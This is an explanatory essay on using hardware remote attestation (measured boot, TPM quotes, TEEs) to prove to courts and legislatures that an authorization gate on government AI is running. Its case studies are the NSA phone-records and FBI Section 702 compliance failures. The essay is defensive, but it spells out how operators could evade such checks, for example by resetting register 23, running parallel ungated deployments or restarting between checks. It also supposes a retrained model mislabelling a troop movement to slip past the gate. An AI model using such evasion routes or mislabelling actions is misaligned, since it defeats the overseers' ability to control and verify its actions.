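# Remote attestation as evidence to courts and legislatures that an AI authorization gate is in force

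## What a court or legislature needs to know about an AI authorization gate

An authorization gate is a program that blocks listed commands to an AI system, or listed actions by it, until the required approvals are present and valid. A government might put one in front of a military planning model so that no official, however senior, could use the model to move troops without others' approval. In remote attestation, a machine proves to a distant party what software it loaded by sending a report that its hardware signs. Cloud companies already offer this to customers who want to know what is running on the computers they rent.

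A newer question is whether remote attestation could serve a judge or a legislature in the same way. An overseer (a court, a legislature or a body acting for one of them) is outside the chain of command that runs the AI system. It cannot log in to the servers, and it normally learns about them from the people whose conduct it has to check.

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes how a gate can decide whether to allow an action. In its routine example, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions) asks to release finished software for live use. The agent declares the action, and the request gets an identifier. Three separate services, which handle testing, code review and security scanning, each send back a signed statement with that identifier and an expiry time. The gate checks each signature against a key that the service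 registered beforehand. It refuses the request if a statement is missing, has expired, or carries the identifier of another request. The design is appealing largely because the agent's intentions and persuasiveness don't affect the decision. The same checks could control a troop movement if three government offices replaced the three services.

### Why outsiders want proof

Governments are already using AI for work that only governments do. The US Department of Defense had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. The uses GAO examined included automatic target recognition and agents. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) cites documents showing the military trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack its adversaries.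 *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that a task force has "mapped out" a whole Cyber Protection Team made of agents.

Intelligence agencies disclose far less. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* draws on leaked documents and procurement requests to conclude that they probably use AI to map relationships, predict movement and identify targets, and that British law exempts them from many rules. Watford (2026) reports in *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* that police departments in the United States use AI to draft reports, analyze evidence and manage surveillance data, and that the rules have not kept up.

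South Korea's declaration of martial law in 2024 shows what changes when software takes over work done by human staff. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 22:27 on December 3 and sent troops toward the National Assembly. Their helicopters needed clearance from Colonel Kim Moon-sang to cross Seoul's airspace. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) recounts that Kim refused three times, beginning at 22:46, because the callers would not give a clear purpose for the flight. The helicopters arrived at 23:40. By then, enough lawmakers were on their way into the building to pass a request to lift martial law, which they did at 01:02. South Korea's defense ministry later credited Kim with delaying the helicopters by 42 minutes, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of National Defense to Commend 11 Service Members*.

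Kim was in effect a one-man authorization gate. Other officers let the orders through. In September 2026 a Seoul court sentenced five former commanders to between nine and 18 years in prison for sending troops and organizing teams to arrest politicians, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). So the human check was inconsistent, and it worked partly because a few people who resisted happened to hold the right posts. But a flight-clearance program that approved every request from the martial law command would not have delayed the helicopters.

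*Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, an essay from the research organization Forethought, argues for oversight by the other branches of government. It expects governments to use the most powerful AI in the areas where they hold exclusive powers, where checks are already weak. Companies are badly placed to police how a government uses their models, because contracts often forbid them to keep any data. Legislatures often lack access and capacity, and much of the activity is secret. Central to the essay's argument is that automation also removes the staff who might refuse an unlawful order or delay carrying it out. Forethought argues that better-behaved AI would not solve this, because a perfectly aligned system that loyally serves the leader of a coup would still be catastrophic.

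Forethought recommends that legislatures write rules for government AI, and that both legislatures and courts gain the means to enforce them: comprehensive logs, automatic flags to oversight bodies, and more capacity for GAO to audit national security systems. Its suggested rules for autonomous weapons include approval by several parties. Forethought's earlier *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) proposed requiring several people's consent for orders to large groups of such weapons, perhaps with a chance for a court to veto unlawful orders.

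The essay concedes that some of these rules may slow adoption. It favors safeguards that do not significantly erode capability, because protecting democracy only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition. This is a serious concern for gates, which slow certain actions by design. How much harm the delay does probably depends on which actions need authorization. Requiring three signatures before a ministry sends troops into its own capital sacrifices little in a war, but requiring them for every air-defense response could lead to serious losses. *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that competition could rush militaries into adopting AI without adequate safeguards, and the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, as GAO describes it, calls for models free of usage-policy limits on lawful military applications. Officials under that kind of pressure have a motive to loosen a gate quietly.

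### An invented example: the ministry's planning model

The country, the ministry and the lawsuit in this example are invented. A defense ministry runs a planning model. Staff describe a goal, and the model drafts orders, selects units and sends the orders over the ministry's command network. (*Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a related real tool.) A statute lists the commands that need special approval, including moving armed units inside the country's own borders, issuing a list of targets and cutting civilian telephone service. For each of these, the gate requires valid approvals from the minister's office, the chief of staff's office and the ministry's legal directorate.

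A judge is hearing a suit by opposition lawmakers, who allege that the ministry used the model to plan a deployment in the capital without the legal directorate's approval. The legislature's audit office must report every year on whether the gate works. Neither the judge nor the audit office has staff inside the ministry, and the ministry tells both that the gate is in force.

That answer bundles together six claims, and any one of them can fail while the rest hold.

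1. The ministry's machine loaded the approved gate software. An engineer might instead have loaded an old version with a test mode that skips the approvals.
2. The software controls every listed command for as long as it runs. If a maintenance account can reach the command network directly, the gate is a decoration.
3. The approved model sits behind the gate. A retrained model might label a troop movement a "logistics exercise", and the gate would then never recognize it as a listed command.
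4. Someone with legitimate authority decided what "approved" means. If the minister alone can approve new versions, then a version that asks for one signature instead of three is approved software too.
5. The hardware's report is true. A thief might have extracted a chip's signing key, or the manufacturer might have helped someone forge a report.
6. Nothing outside the gate does the same work. A second copy of the model on another server, with no gate in front of it, would be a parallel deployment.

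*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) addresses a similar problem for AI treaties between states but divides it differently. Under its scheme, a party's declarations about its computers must be accurate, adhere to policy and be complete. The claims about the loaded software, the model and the hardware then concern accuracy. The claim that the gate controls every listed command concerns policy, and the claim that there is no parallel deployment concerns completeness. The scheme has no separate category for who has the right to set the policy, perhaps because the parties to a treaty settle that when they sign. Within a single government, that question could easily become the main dispute, because the executive that runs the gate will usually want to approve the gate's software as well.

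### The cryptography that a signed report depends on

A hash is a short number that a fixed formula computes from a file of any length. Anyone with the file can recompute it, and for the formulas in common use, nobody has found a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. SHA-256 is one of these formulas. Its hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, but with a period added at the end of the sentence, the hash begins ef537f25. Changing a "3" to a "2" in the gate's code would alter its hash just as thoroughly. A measurement is a hash that hardware records when it loads software. The overseer compares it with a reference value, which is the measurement that the approved software should produce.

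A public key and a private key are a pair of numbers that a computer generates together. The holder keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who asks. With modern keys, there is no known practical way to work out the private key from the public key. In the example, the legal directorate's private key is stored on a smart card in the director's safe, while the gate, the judge and the audit office have copies of the public key.

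The smart card makes a digital signature by combining a message with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the matching private key made the signature and that the message has not changed since. If the directorate signs an approval for request 417 and someone edits the number to 418, the check fails. The check cannot show whether the director read the request or whether a colleague borrowed the card.

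The judge also has to know whose public key she is holding. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular holder. In a certificate chain, each key signs a certificate for the next one. The chip manufacturer's top-level key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the key inside the ministry's chip, which signs the report. The judge can check the whole chain with only the top-level key, which the manufacturer publishes. Gloria Z points out that without the chain, the judge would know only that some key had signed the hash. Even with the chain, she has to trust the manufacturer. The hardware and the manufacturer's key are together called the root of trust because there is nothing beneath them that she could check.

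A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a computer whose contents the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), it is isolated even from the operating system and the hypervisor, the software that divides one computer into several virtual ones. Intel, AMD and Arm have each designed a version. If the gate runs inside a TEE that encrypts its memory, a ministry administrator with full control of the server can still switch the machine off, but will see only scrambled data when trying to read the gate's memory.

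The TEE holds measurements of what it loaded, recorded during a wider start-up process called measured boot. On request, the chip signs these measurements to produce an attestation report. According to the same paper, the report's strength depends on how well the manufacturer built the TEE, whether the reference values are current, and the manufacturer's signing system. *AI Identity* (2026) adds that a TEE faithfully runs whatever code it receives. A report can therefore show the judge that the ministry loaded version 7 of the gate, but not whether version 7 should have been approved.

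### Why the ministry's word, or its log, cannot settle the matter

Officials can make false statements about a system without lying. *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that GAO surveyed ten parts of the Defense Department about one AI system each, and three did not know whether the system's outputs would be continuously monitored after deployment. GAO cautioned that the ten cases do not represent the whole department, but officials who lack such basic facts about their own systems are poorly placed to swear to what software a server loaded. They may also have little expert help. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon office responsible for this area had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. In 2009, a US surveillance court learned that it had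 been relying on inaccurate official descriptions of this kind of software control.

A supplier can provide some assurance itself. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI commits to running its own safety software on classified deployments, and says this will let it "independently verify" that its red lines, such as the one against mass domestic surveillance, are not crossed. This is a useful check from outside the department, but the published terms give courts and legislatures no way to confirm OpenAI's findings. The department can also replace a supplier. The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's proposed limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, insisting on "all lawful purposes", and by September 2026 an official said the move of classified work to other vendors was about 90% complete, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off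 Anthropic by October*.

*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes a log in which hashes link each authorization decision to the ones before it, so that a later edit breaks the chain. Each entry is signed with a key that never leaves its key-management service. The paper still requires the log to be checked on a machine the vendor does not run, because any other arrangement "routes the question through the party being asked." It also reports an error that the developers had to fix, in which every record in a window verified but the window did not cover the whole log. The log still has a weakness as evidence, because the operator controls the infrastructure that signs it.

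This weakness is decisive for the invented ministry, which controls the signing key. Suppose the audit office receives 2,000 log entries, all with valid signatures and all showing three approvals. The ministry could have produced them while the gate was off, or built a new chain over a weekend and left out embarrassing entries. If a second copy of the model was running elsewhere, even a fully accurate log could omit the deployment that the lawmakers are suing over.

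*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, distinguishes monitoring, which gives a regulator a report of what happened, from verification, which checks whether that report is true. The ministry's log is monitoring. An attestation report can contribute to verification because it is signed with a different key. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), which applies the method to safety filters on AI agents, the party with something to prove cannot forge the report because it is signed with the TEE platform's key, not that party's own. Likewise, the ministry owns the server, but if the hardware works as designed, the ministry cannot make the chip sign a measurement of software that the chip did not load.

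## What happened when a US court relied on descriptions of a software gate

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rules in secret on US surveillance for national security. In May 2006 it began allowing the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect phone companies' call records in bulk, including records of calls by Americans whom nobody was investigating. In exchange, the government proposed limits on the use of the records, and the court made them binding. The NSA could search the records with a phone number or other identifier only if it had a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the identifier was linked to one of the groups the agency was tracking.

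The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court was in much the same position as the judge in the invented lawsuit. Approval had to come before the action, software carried out many of the actions, and the court knew the software mainly from the NSA's own reports. The court's *Order* (2009), which Judge Reggie Walton issued on March 2 in docket BR 08-13, describes how badly this arrangement worked.

### The phone-records order of 2009

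The longest-running failure involved an "alert list" of identifiers that interested the NSA's counterterrorism analysts. Every day, a program compared the list with incoming call records and flagged any matches. On January 15, 2009, the list held 17,835 identifiers, but the NSA had established the required suspicion for only 1,935 of them. The program had made forbidden comparisons with thousands of identifiers every day since the court first authorized the collection.

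The NSA said some of its staff had thought the restriction applied only to "archived" data, meaning records already stored in certain databases. The alert list ran on records as they came in, so on that reading the restriction did not cover it. Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity." It would have let the NSA decide when the restriction applied, because the NSA decided when to archive a record.

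The court required each application to renew the program to include a report on how the limits were working. In the first report, in August 2006, the government described an alert list of 3,980 numbers and stated that every foreign number on it had met the standard. It used similar wording in every later report, up to December 2008. An NSA lawyer had drafted the passage and asked colleagues to check that everything in it was "absolutely true", but the people who knew the program did not correct it. The NSA later told the court that its intelligence staff and its lawyers had meant different things by the same terms, and that there was "no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system.

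The witnesses' sincere misunderstanding of their own software was in one respect worse than lying, because cross-examination can expose a witness who hides the truth but would have achieved little here. Even in March 2009, Walton concluded that nobody "inside or outside of the NSA" could say with adequate certainty whether the agency was complying.

Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts also manually searched the phone records with 2,373 foreign identifiers that nobody had checked against the standard. They had been trained on the court's rules but did not realize they were searching the restricted data. The NSA suspended their access until they had more training, and it changed the access tool so that analysts had to switch on access to the phone records and acknowledge doing so. One analyst never installed the new version and ran searches with five unchecked identifiers. Then, between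 about December 10, 2008 and January 23, 2009, two analysts used another 280 unchecked identifiers, apparently with the new tool fully in place. As the order describes it, the new tool made analysts notice which data they were opening but did not stop them from searching with an identifier that nobody had approved.

Meanwhile, the NSA's director had ordered an engineering review of the whole system. In February 2009, reviewers found a second automated tool, its name redacted in the public version of the order, that had been running forbidden searches since May 2006. Within days, the NSA added a block that was supposed to keep all automated processes away from the data and stop analysts from searching on unapproved numbers. This block was a much stronger gate than the acknowledgment screen, and the government argued that the court didn't need to do anything further.

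Walton disagreed, partly because of what the government had told another judge of the same court about filters meant to prevent the NSA from collecting too much. Configuration errors had made some of those filters ineffective. A recently deployed system lacked a software patch that might have prevented one incident. At one site, the filter had not worked since the site went live on July 30, 2008, and the NSA established this only in January 2009. For about five months, an official could truthfully have told the court that the site had a filter, even though it did not work. Walton refused to accept "the mere introduction of technological remedies" as showing that a problem was solved.

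He let the NSA keep collecting the records, since the government had said repeatedly that they were vital to national security, but he cut off nearly all use of them. Technical staff could open the data to check its integrity, to ensure compliance, or to build and test new safeguards. The government had to ask the court's permission for intelligence searches case by case. If there was an imminent threat to someone's life, it could search first but had to notify the court by 5 p.m. on the next business day. To regain normal access, the government had to complete the engineering review, report any further violations and provide a sworn statement that its technical fixes had been "tested and demonstrated to be successful."

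The agency lost routine use of a program it considered vital, largely because it could not show that it was following the rules. An executive branch that expects to face a judge like Walton has a selfish reason to want proof of compliance that outsiders will accept.

### The FBI search tool that left no record

A similar problem arose in a different program 15 years later. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies compel US communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. The agencies inevitably pick up messages from Americans who write to those foreigners. The FBI can search its share of this material for an American's messages, but since April 2024 a statute has required a supervisor or lawyer to approve each search first. The agent must also record a reason, and the Justice Department must audit every one of these searches.

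One of the FBI's main systems had a tool called the participants filter, which dated from 2014. After running a search, an agent could open a list of people who had communicated with a surveillance target, pick one, and read that person's messages. The FBI regarded this as filtering results it already had. Justice Department reviewers questioned that view in August 2024 and by February 2025 had concluded that each selection ran a new search of the raw data, with the chosen person's account as the search term. The tool had never prompted anyone for an approval or a reason, and it did not log its uses as searches.

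The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) reports that the FBI had switched the tool off, and that the Justice Department had no historical data for checking whether past searches were proper. The court approved the program for another year anyway, after weighing this with the rest of the agencies' record. The same opinion describes a coding error in a November 2020 software update that stopped an FBI system from deleting some emails and chats on schedule. The FBI wrongly kept about 72 million items, and its staff opened 130,514 of them after they should have been deleted.

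How much harm the participants filter did is disputed. Staff at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, wrote the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), and no quorum of the Board voted on it. The staff judged the privacy risks "likely to have been minimal" because the filter nearly always returned only messages that the agent's first search had already found. They add that the FBI has since rebuilt the tool, which now prompts agents for the required information and counts each use as a search. They also regard the wider reforms as a success so far, as the FBI's reported searches for Americans fell by 87%, from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025.

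The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) treats the episode as a systematic violation of the 2024 law. The center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, argues that the reported decline for 2024 rests on incomplete data because nobody counted searches made through the filter. It adds that the improved compliance figures can't be accepted as reported because nobody audited those searches.

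The Board's staff have a good argument that few agents saw messages they could not have reached anyway. But the rules on searching for Americans are meant to control why an agent singles someone out, as well as what the agent can reach. An agent who searches for a foreign target and then picks an American journalist from the list has done what requires approval, even if the journalist's emails were already in the first results. The Justice Department acknowledged that the filter might have produced improper searches of this kind. It found no sign that any had occurred, but without records they would have been hard to find. The Brennan Center is clearly right about the statistics, because a compliance rate covers only the searches that somebody counted.

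On March 17, 2026, the court renewed the program for another year but raised concerns about filtering tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies, according to Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026). Press reports cited by the Brennan Center describe a second FBI tool, similar to the one the Justice Department had shut down but apparently used with the department's approval. The court classed the use of these tools as searches of Americans and ordered the agencies to rebuild them, according to VPNLab's *Senators* (2026), which summarizes reporting by WIRED and The New York Times. The Justice Department is appealing parts of the ruling.

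The public can't check any of this because the ruling is still secret, though some senators have read it. Senator Ron Wyden (2026) wrote to colleagues in June that it describes "serious abuses". The legal deadline for releasing it passed on September 13, and the privacy group EPIC sued to obtain it on November 24. *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it was still unpublished on November 28. Section 702 lapsed on June 12, but collection continues under the March ruling, which runs until March 2027. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that, as of November 18, Congress had not settled whether to renew the law through the annual defense bill. The public is debating renewal without knowing what the judge found about the software that is supposed to restrain the surveillance.

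### Which failures attestation could have exposed

Suppose that in 2008 the court could have required attestation reports from the NSA's machines, with a reference value for each piece of software the NSA had told the court about. The easiest case is the analyst who never installed the new access tool. That analyst's computer still had the old version, which would have had a different hash, so its report would not have matched. If the NSA had set up its database to answer only after receiving a matching report, the analyst could not have run any of the five searches.

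Attestation would have revealed the missing patch nearly as easily. A system without the patch produces a different measurement from one with it, so the court's verifier would have flagged the mismatch on the first day, but only if somebody had updated the reference value. If the approved list still contained the unpatched version, the report would have matched, and the court would have been confident that the patch was installed when it was not.

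It is less clear whether attestation would have exposed the filter that never worked. If the machine measured its settings as well as its programs, a report could have revealed that someone had loaded the wrong settings, but not that the approved settings were themselves wrong. A functional test, which checks whether the filter rejects a record that it should reject, would have been more reliable. Attestation would still have been useful afterwards, because a laboratory test covers only the laboratory's copy, and a matching measurement can show that the site loaded the same software and settings. Meeting Walton's demand for fixes that the government had "tested and demonstrated to be successful" therefore requires both the test and attestation.

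Attestation would have done much less about the alert list. As far as the order shows, the program was doing what the NSA had built it to do, and the agency's lawyers had approved the procedure. An attestation report would have given the court accurate, signed proof of which program the NSA was running, but it would not have corrected the court's misunderstanding of what that program did. Attestation does have an indirect benefit, because a measurement identifies one exact program, whereas the NSA's description could stop matching the software without anyone noticing. With the source code and a way to match it to the measurement, an expert working for the court could have looked for the step that checks each identifier's approval and found that it was missing. This would have required someone to read the code and know which rule it was supposed to follow.

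The same is true of the 280 identifiers that two analysts used with the new access tool. The analysts apparently had the right version, which allowed the searches. The FBI's participants filter was part of an approved system for about a decade, and the mistake was the failure to classify its use as a search. The 2020 coding error came in an official update, so a machine running the faulty code would have matched the reference value for that update.

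The NSA's second automated tool escaped scrutiny for a different reason. The court did not know it existed, so it would not have asked for a report from it. This is a small version of the parallel deployment problem. The reports would have been useful only if the database had refused access to every program that failed to send one. The tool would then have stopped working, and someone would have had to explain what it was.

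By this count, attestation would probably have exposed two of the failures, might have exposed a third, and would have missed most of the violations. But the count is of mistakes, or at least of what the agencies described as mistakes. Someone trying to get around the invented ministry's gate might well load an old version with a test mode, a change that a measurement would detect. A careful official who knew about the reports would choose a route the reports don't cover, such as an undeclared tool or a convenient reading of the statute.

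The court learned of every violation described in the 2009 order from the government's own notices and filings, and Justice Department reviewers discovered the participants filter. The executive's internal checks did eventually work, but the alert list had run for more than two years before the court learned the truth, and the filter had run for about ten. A court can't count on such notices from an agency that is deliberately hiding something. Attestation would give the court at least some information that doesn't depend on the agency's candor.

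Adding that kind of check to old systems could be slow. The 2024 law required a study of whether the FBI could monitor its own compliance in near-real time. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the study concluded in May 2025 that the FBI lacked the resources to deploy the technology within a year. The Board's staff describe the FBI's systems as complicated and hard to update for compliance. A government only now buying AI systems can specify these checks before it depends on the software.

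### What military AI agreements offer instead

OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon relies on the company's own safety software to detect breaches of its red lines. This kind of check by a supplier would have addressed one weakness of the NSA's program, because a company that built a model and its safety software should have people who understand how they work and who don't report to the officials whose conduct is in question. A supplier might also object to a strained reading of a limit, which the NSA's own lawyers did not do.

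A court or legislature, though, would then be relying on the company's word instead of the agency's. If OpenAI's safety software stopped working at one site, as the NSA's filter did in 2008, Congress wouldn't know until OpenAI or the Pentagon noticed and reported it. The company would also be in an awkward position to testify against a customer that can take its business elsewhere, as Anthropic found.

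A contract could require the supplier's safety software to run on hardware that produces attestation reports, and require those reports to go to an inspector general or a congressional committee as well as to the company. Congress could then discover an outdated version or a missing patch without waiting for either party to disclose it. The reports would not settle an argument about what counts as "mass domestic surveillance", similar to the NSA's argument with Walton over the word "archived".

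## How code signing, measured boot and remote attestation produce a signed report

Suppose the audit office in the invented example wants to know whether the ministry's server loaded version 7 of the gate. The office can't rely on the version number the gate reports, because an engineer who had altered the gate could make it report any number. The record has to come from something that ran before the gate and be stored where the gate can't change it. The server therefore has to start building the record as soon as it is switched on.

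### From power-on to the gate

Gloria Z sets out the usual order in which a server starts its software. The processor first runs a small program that the manufacturer built into the chip's read-only memory. That program loads the firmware, which gets the memory and attached devices working. The firmware loads the bootloader, which finds and starts the operating system's kernel. The kernel controls the hardware for every other program. If the server hosts several virtual machines, a hypervisor starts too. The server can run an application such as the gate only after these steps.

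At each handover, one program has the next one in memory but has not started it. This is a good time to check the next program's signature or record its hash. A signature check and a recorded hash give an overseer quite different information.

In code signing, the ministry's release office signs each official version of the gate with its private key, and the signature shows who approved the software. In secure boot, the firmware holds a list of public keys and starts a bootloader only if it has a valid signature from one of them. The bootloader can apply the same rule to the kernel, and the kernel to the gate.

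This keeps out software that an intruder wrote, but it is weak against the ministry's own engineers. Suppose version 5 had a test mode that skipped the approvals. It was an official release, so its signature is still valid, and unless somebody has revoked it, secure boot will start it just as it would version 7. The check also happens entirely inside the server, where the audit office can't see it.

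In measured boot, each program hashes the next one, whoever signed it, and stores the result before starting it. The stored hashes show what the machine loaded. Measured boot would let version 5 run but would record its hash. Osborn and Challener (2013) write that a trusted machine should ideally measure all software before executing it.

A server can do both, which is useful to an overseer. On an ordinary PC, the firmware also measures its own secure-boot settings, including the public keys it accepts. If the ministry quietly added a signing key to run unofficial versions, that measurement would change.

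### Why a program cannot erase its own record

The hashes must be stored where later programs can't overwrite them. On many computers this is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security component with its own memory and keys. A TPM stores measurements in registers, each just large enough for one hash. The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the TPM standards, requires at least 24 of these registers in its current draft for PCs.

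Software can't write a value of its choice into a register. It can only send the TPM a hash and have the TPM mix that hash into whatever the register already holds. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) calls this operation "extend" and says that, apart from a reset, it is the only way to change a register. For a measured program, the rule is:

new value = H(old value ‖ H(component))

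Here H is the hash function, and ‖ means that the TPM joins two numbers end to end before hashing them.

For simplicity, the example uses one register for all the measurements. The register starts at zero, and the server loads its firmware, bootloader, kernel and gate, whose hashes are f, b, k and g. If an engineer changes one line of the gate so that it requires two approvals instead of three, the gate's hash changes from g to x.

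| Program loaded | Register on the approved server | Register on the altered server |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | 0 |
| Firmware | R1 = H(0 ‖ f) | R1 |
| Bootloader | R2 = H(R1 ‖ b) | R2 |
| Kernel | R3 = H(R2 ‖ k) | R3 |
| Gate | R4 = H(R3 ‖ g) | X4 = H(R3 ‖ x) |

The two servers match until the last step, where X4 looks nothing like R4.

The engineer would like to turn X4 back into R4. Sending the TPM the approved gate's hash, g, would produce H(X4 ‖ g), which still depends on X4. The engineer would need a number y for which H(X4 ‖ y) equals R4. For the hash function SHA-256, nobody knows a better method than guessing, and the expected number of guesses has 78 digits. Arthur and Challener's *Platform Configuration Registers* explains that software can't remove a measurement once it is recorded, because the calculation is one-way.

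Restarting the server returns the register to zero. The engineer could then load the approved gate and get R4, but the approved gate would be the one running. The engineer cannot get R4 while the altered gate is running, because the kernel measures the gate before starting it. The altered gate's hash is therefore in the register before that gate can do anything.

A modified kernel could measure the approved gate and then start the altered one. But the bootloader measured the kernel, so the modification would change k and every value after it. A modified bootloader would change b in the same way. The same reasoning applies down to the first program in read-only memory, which nothing measures. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework* (2025) acknowledges that a root of trust can't produce meaningful proof about itself. The audit office therefore needs to check every layer under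 the gate, because a correct hash for the gate is weak evidence if an unknown kernel supplied it.

The choice of register for the measurement also matters. The Trusted Computing Group's *PC Client Specific Platform TPM Profile for TPM 2.0* (draft, December 2025) allows no command to reset registers 0 to 15 while the machine is running. Ordinary software can reset register 16, which is for debugging, and register 23, which the draft labels "Application Specific". Putting the gate's measurement in register 23 would be a serious mistake, though the label makes it look suitable. An engineer could load the altered gate, reset register 23, and extend it with the approved gate's hash. The TPM's signed reports would then appear to show that the approved gate was running.

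### From the register to a verdict

A final value such as X4 shows the audit office that something is wrong but not what. The server therefore also keeps an event log, which lists each measured item with its hash and the register the hash went into. In the real log shown in strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events*, the first 17 numbered entries are for items such as firmware, drivers and settings, and their hashes go into four different registers.

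The log sits on an ordinary disk, where the ministry could edit it, but the verifier can detect an edit. The verifier repeats the extend calculation from zero using the hashes in the log, then compares the result with the value the TPM signed. If someone had replaced x with g in the log, the calculation would give R4, but the signed value would be X4. If the two values match, the verifier knows that the hashes in the log are genuine and can look them up one by one.

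But the agreement covers only what went into a register. Three other entries in strongSwan's log carry the warning "Not extended into PCR!" (a PCR is a TPM register), so nothing protects them from editing. A description in the log can also be false, so an entry labelled "gate version 7" proves nothing unless the hash beside it is the one for version 7.

#### The challenge

The ministry could save a good report in January and send it again every month, whatever the server was running by then. To prevent this, the audit office sends a new long random number, called a nonce, with each request. The TPM includes the nonce in what it signs. Since nobody could have known the number in advance, the audit office can be sure that the TPM signed the report after the request.

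The nonce does not date the measurements. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has published a general design for remote attestation. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) warns that a machine may have recorded its measurements long before it signed them. If the ministry's server last started in September, a report from this morning is a new signature on September's measurements. This is usually acceptable for the gate, because anything the server measured since then would also have changed the registers.

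However, an engineer could run the altered gate for a week and restart with the approved one before the next request arrived. A TPM counts its own resets and includes the count in its signed reports, so the audit office could see that somebody had restarted the server, but not what it ran in between. The Trusted Computing Group points out that the interval between checks determines how long a change can go unnoticed. More frequent checks take more computing time. An overseer who suspects bad faith should also make the requests at unpredictable times, since a check on the first of every month is easy to prepare for.

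Signed timestamps can replace nonces, but only if the operator can't alter the clock. According to Birkholz and colleagues, many TEEs have access only to a clock outside the protected area. A nonce doesn't require a trusted clock, because the audit office relies only on a random number it generated itself.

#### The signature

The audit office specifies which registers the report should cover. The TPM joins their values, hashes them, and signs the hash together with the nonce and the list of registers. This produces an attestation report, which TPM engineers call a quote.

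Under the Trusted Computing Group's rules, a request can name a register that the TPM does not have, and the TPM leaves it out without reporting an error. A report might therefore have a valid signature and cover the firmware and bootloader, but omit the register that holds the gate's hash. The verifier has to check which registers the report lists, because they may differ from the ones the audit office requested.

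The signed report contains only the combined hash of the register values, so the verifier gets the individual values separately. If a program extends a register between the signing and the reading of those values, they won't match the hash, and an uncompromised server will appear to fail. The usual fix is to repeat the request. An overseer should expect some of these harmless failures and have a procedure for telling them apart from real ones.

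#### The certificates and the comparison

The verifier must next confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip, which it does by following the manufacturer's certificate chain. For AMD's server processors, Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* describes a chain of three keys, the last of which belongs to a single chip.

The chip derives its key from a secret unique to that chip and the version numbers of its security firmware. AMD's certificate for the key lists the same version numbers. A guide on the IETF's wiki explains that the verifier compares these numbers with the versions in the report. The audit office can therefore find out whether the ministry has installed AMD's latest security fixes.

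The verifier then compares the measurements with its reference values. Birkholz and colleagues allow the comparison to be a simple match, a range check, or a test of membership in a set of accepted values. The audit office might accept either of two gate versions, any firmware above a certain version number, and only one kernel. It should also require debugging to be off. AMD's technology has a setting that allows debugging, and when it is on, the operator can read and change a virtual machine's memory even if the machine loaded exactly the right software.

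Under the IETF's design, a machine counts as non-compliant until a verifier produces an authentic result showing that it complies. This is a sensible default for an overseer. If the ministry's server doesn't answer, the audit office should record a failed check instead of a missing one.

### Who does which job

*RFC 9334* gives names to the parties in this process, and most newer technical documents use those names. It calls the attestation report "Evidence", a word that has a different meaning in court.

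| Role | Job | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the attestation report | The ministry's server |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware that records and signs the measurements | The chip manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements that approved software should produce | Often a manufacturer, but open to dispute here |
| Verifier | Checks the report and signs a result | A program that the audit office runs |
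| Relying party | Uses the result to make a decision | The judge or the audit office |

The IETF's design allows one party to hold several roles, so the ministry could run the server, supply the reference values and operate the verifier. That arrangement would be worth very little to the judge, who would again have to take the ministry's word.

The verifier's result can reach the judge by two routes. In what the IETF calls the passport model, the ministry's server sends its report to the verifier, gets back a signed result, and shows that result to whoever asks. In the background-check model, the server gives its report to the judge, who passes it to a verifier and receives the result directly.

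The background-check model suits a lawsuit better because, with the passport model, the ministry could collect ten results and show the judge only the nine that passed. The ministry would still have a legitimate reason to prefer the passport model, because a full report reveals which firmware a military server runs, and an attacker could use this to look for known weaknesses. Birkholz and colleagues therefore advise that machines send such reports only to verifiers they trust. As a compromise, staff with security clearance at the audit office could run the verifier and send every result, including failures, straight to the judge as a signed pass or fail without the technical details.

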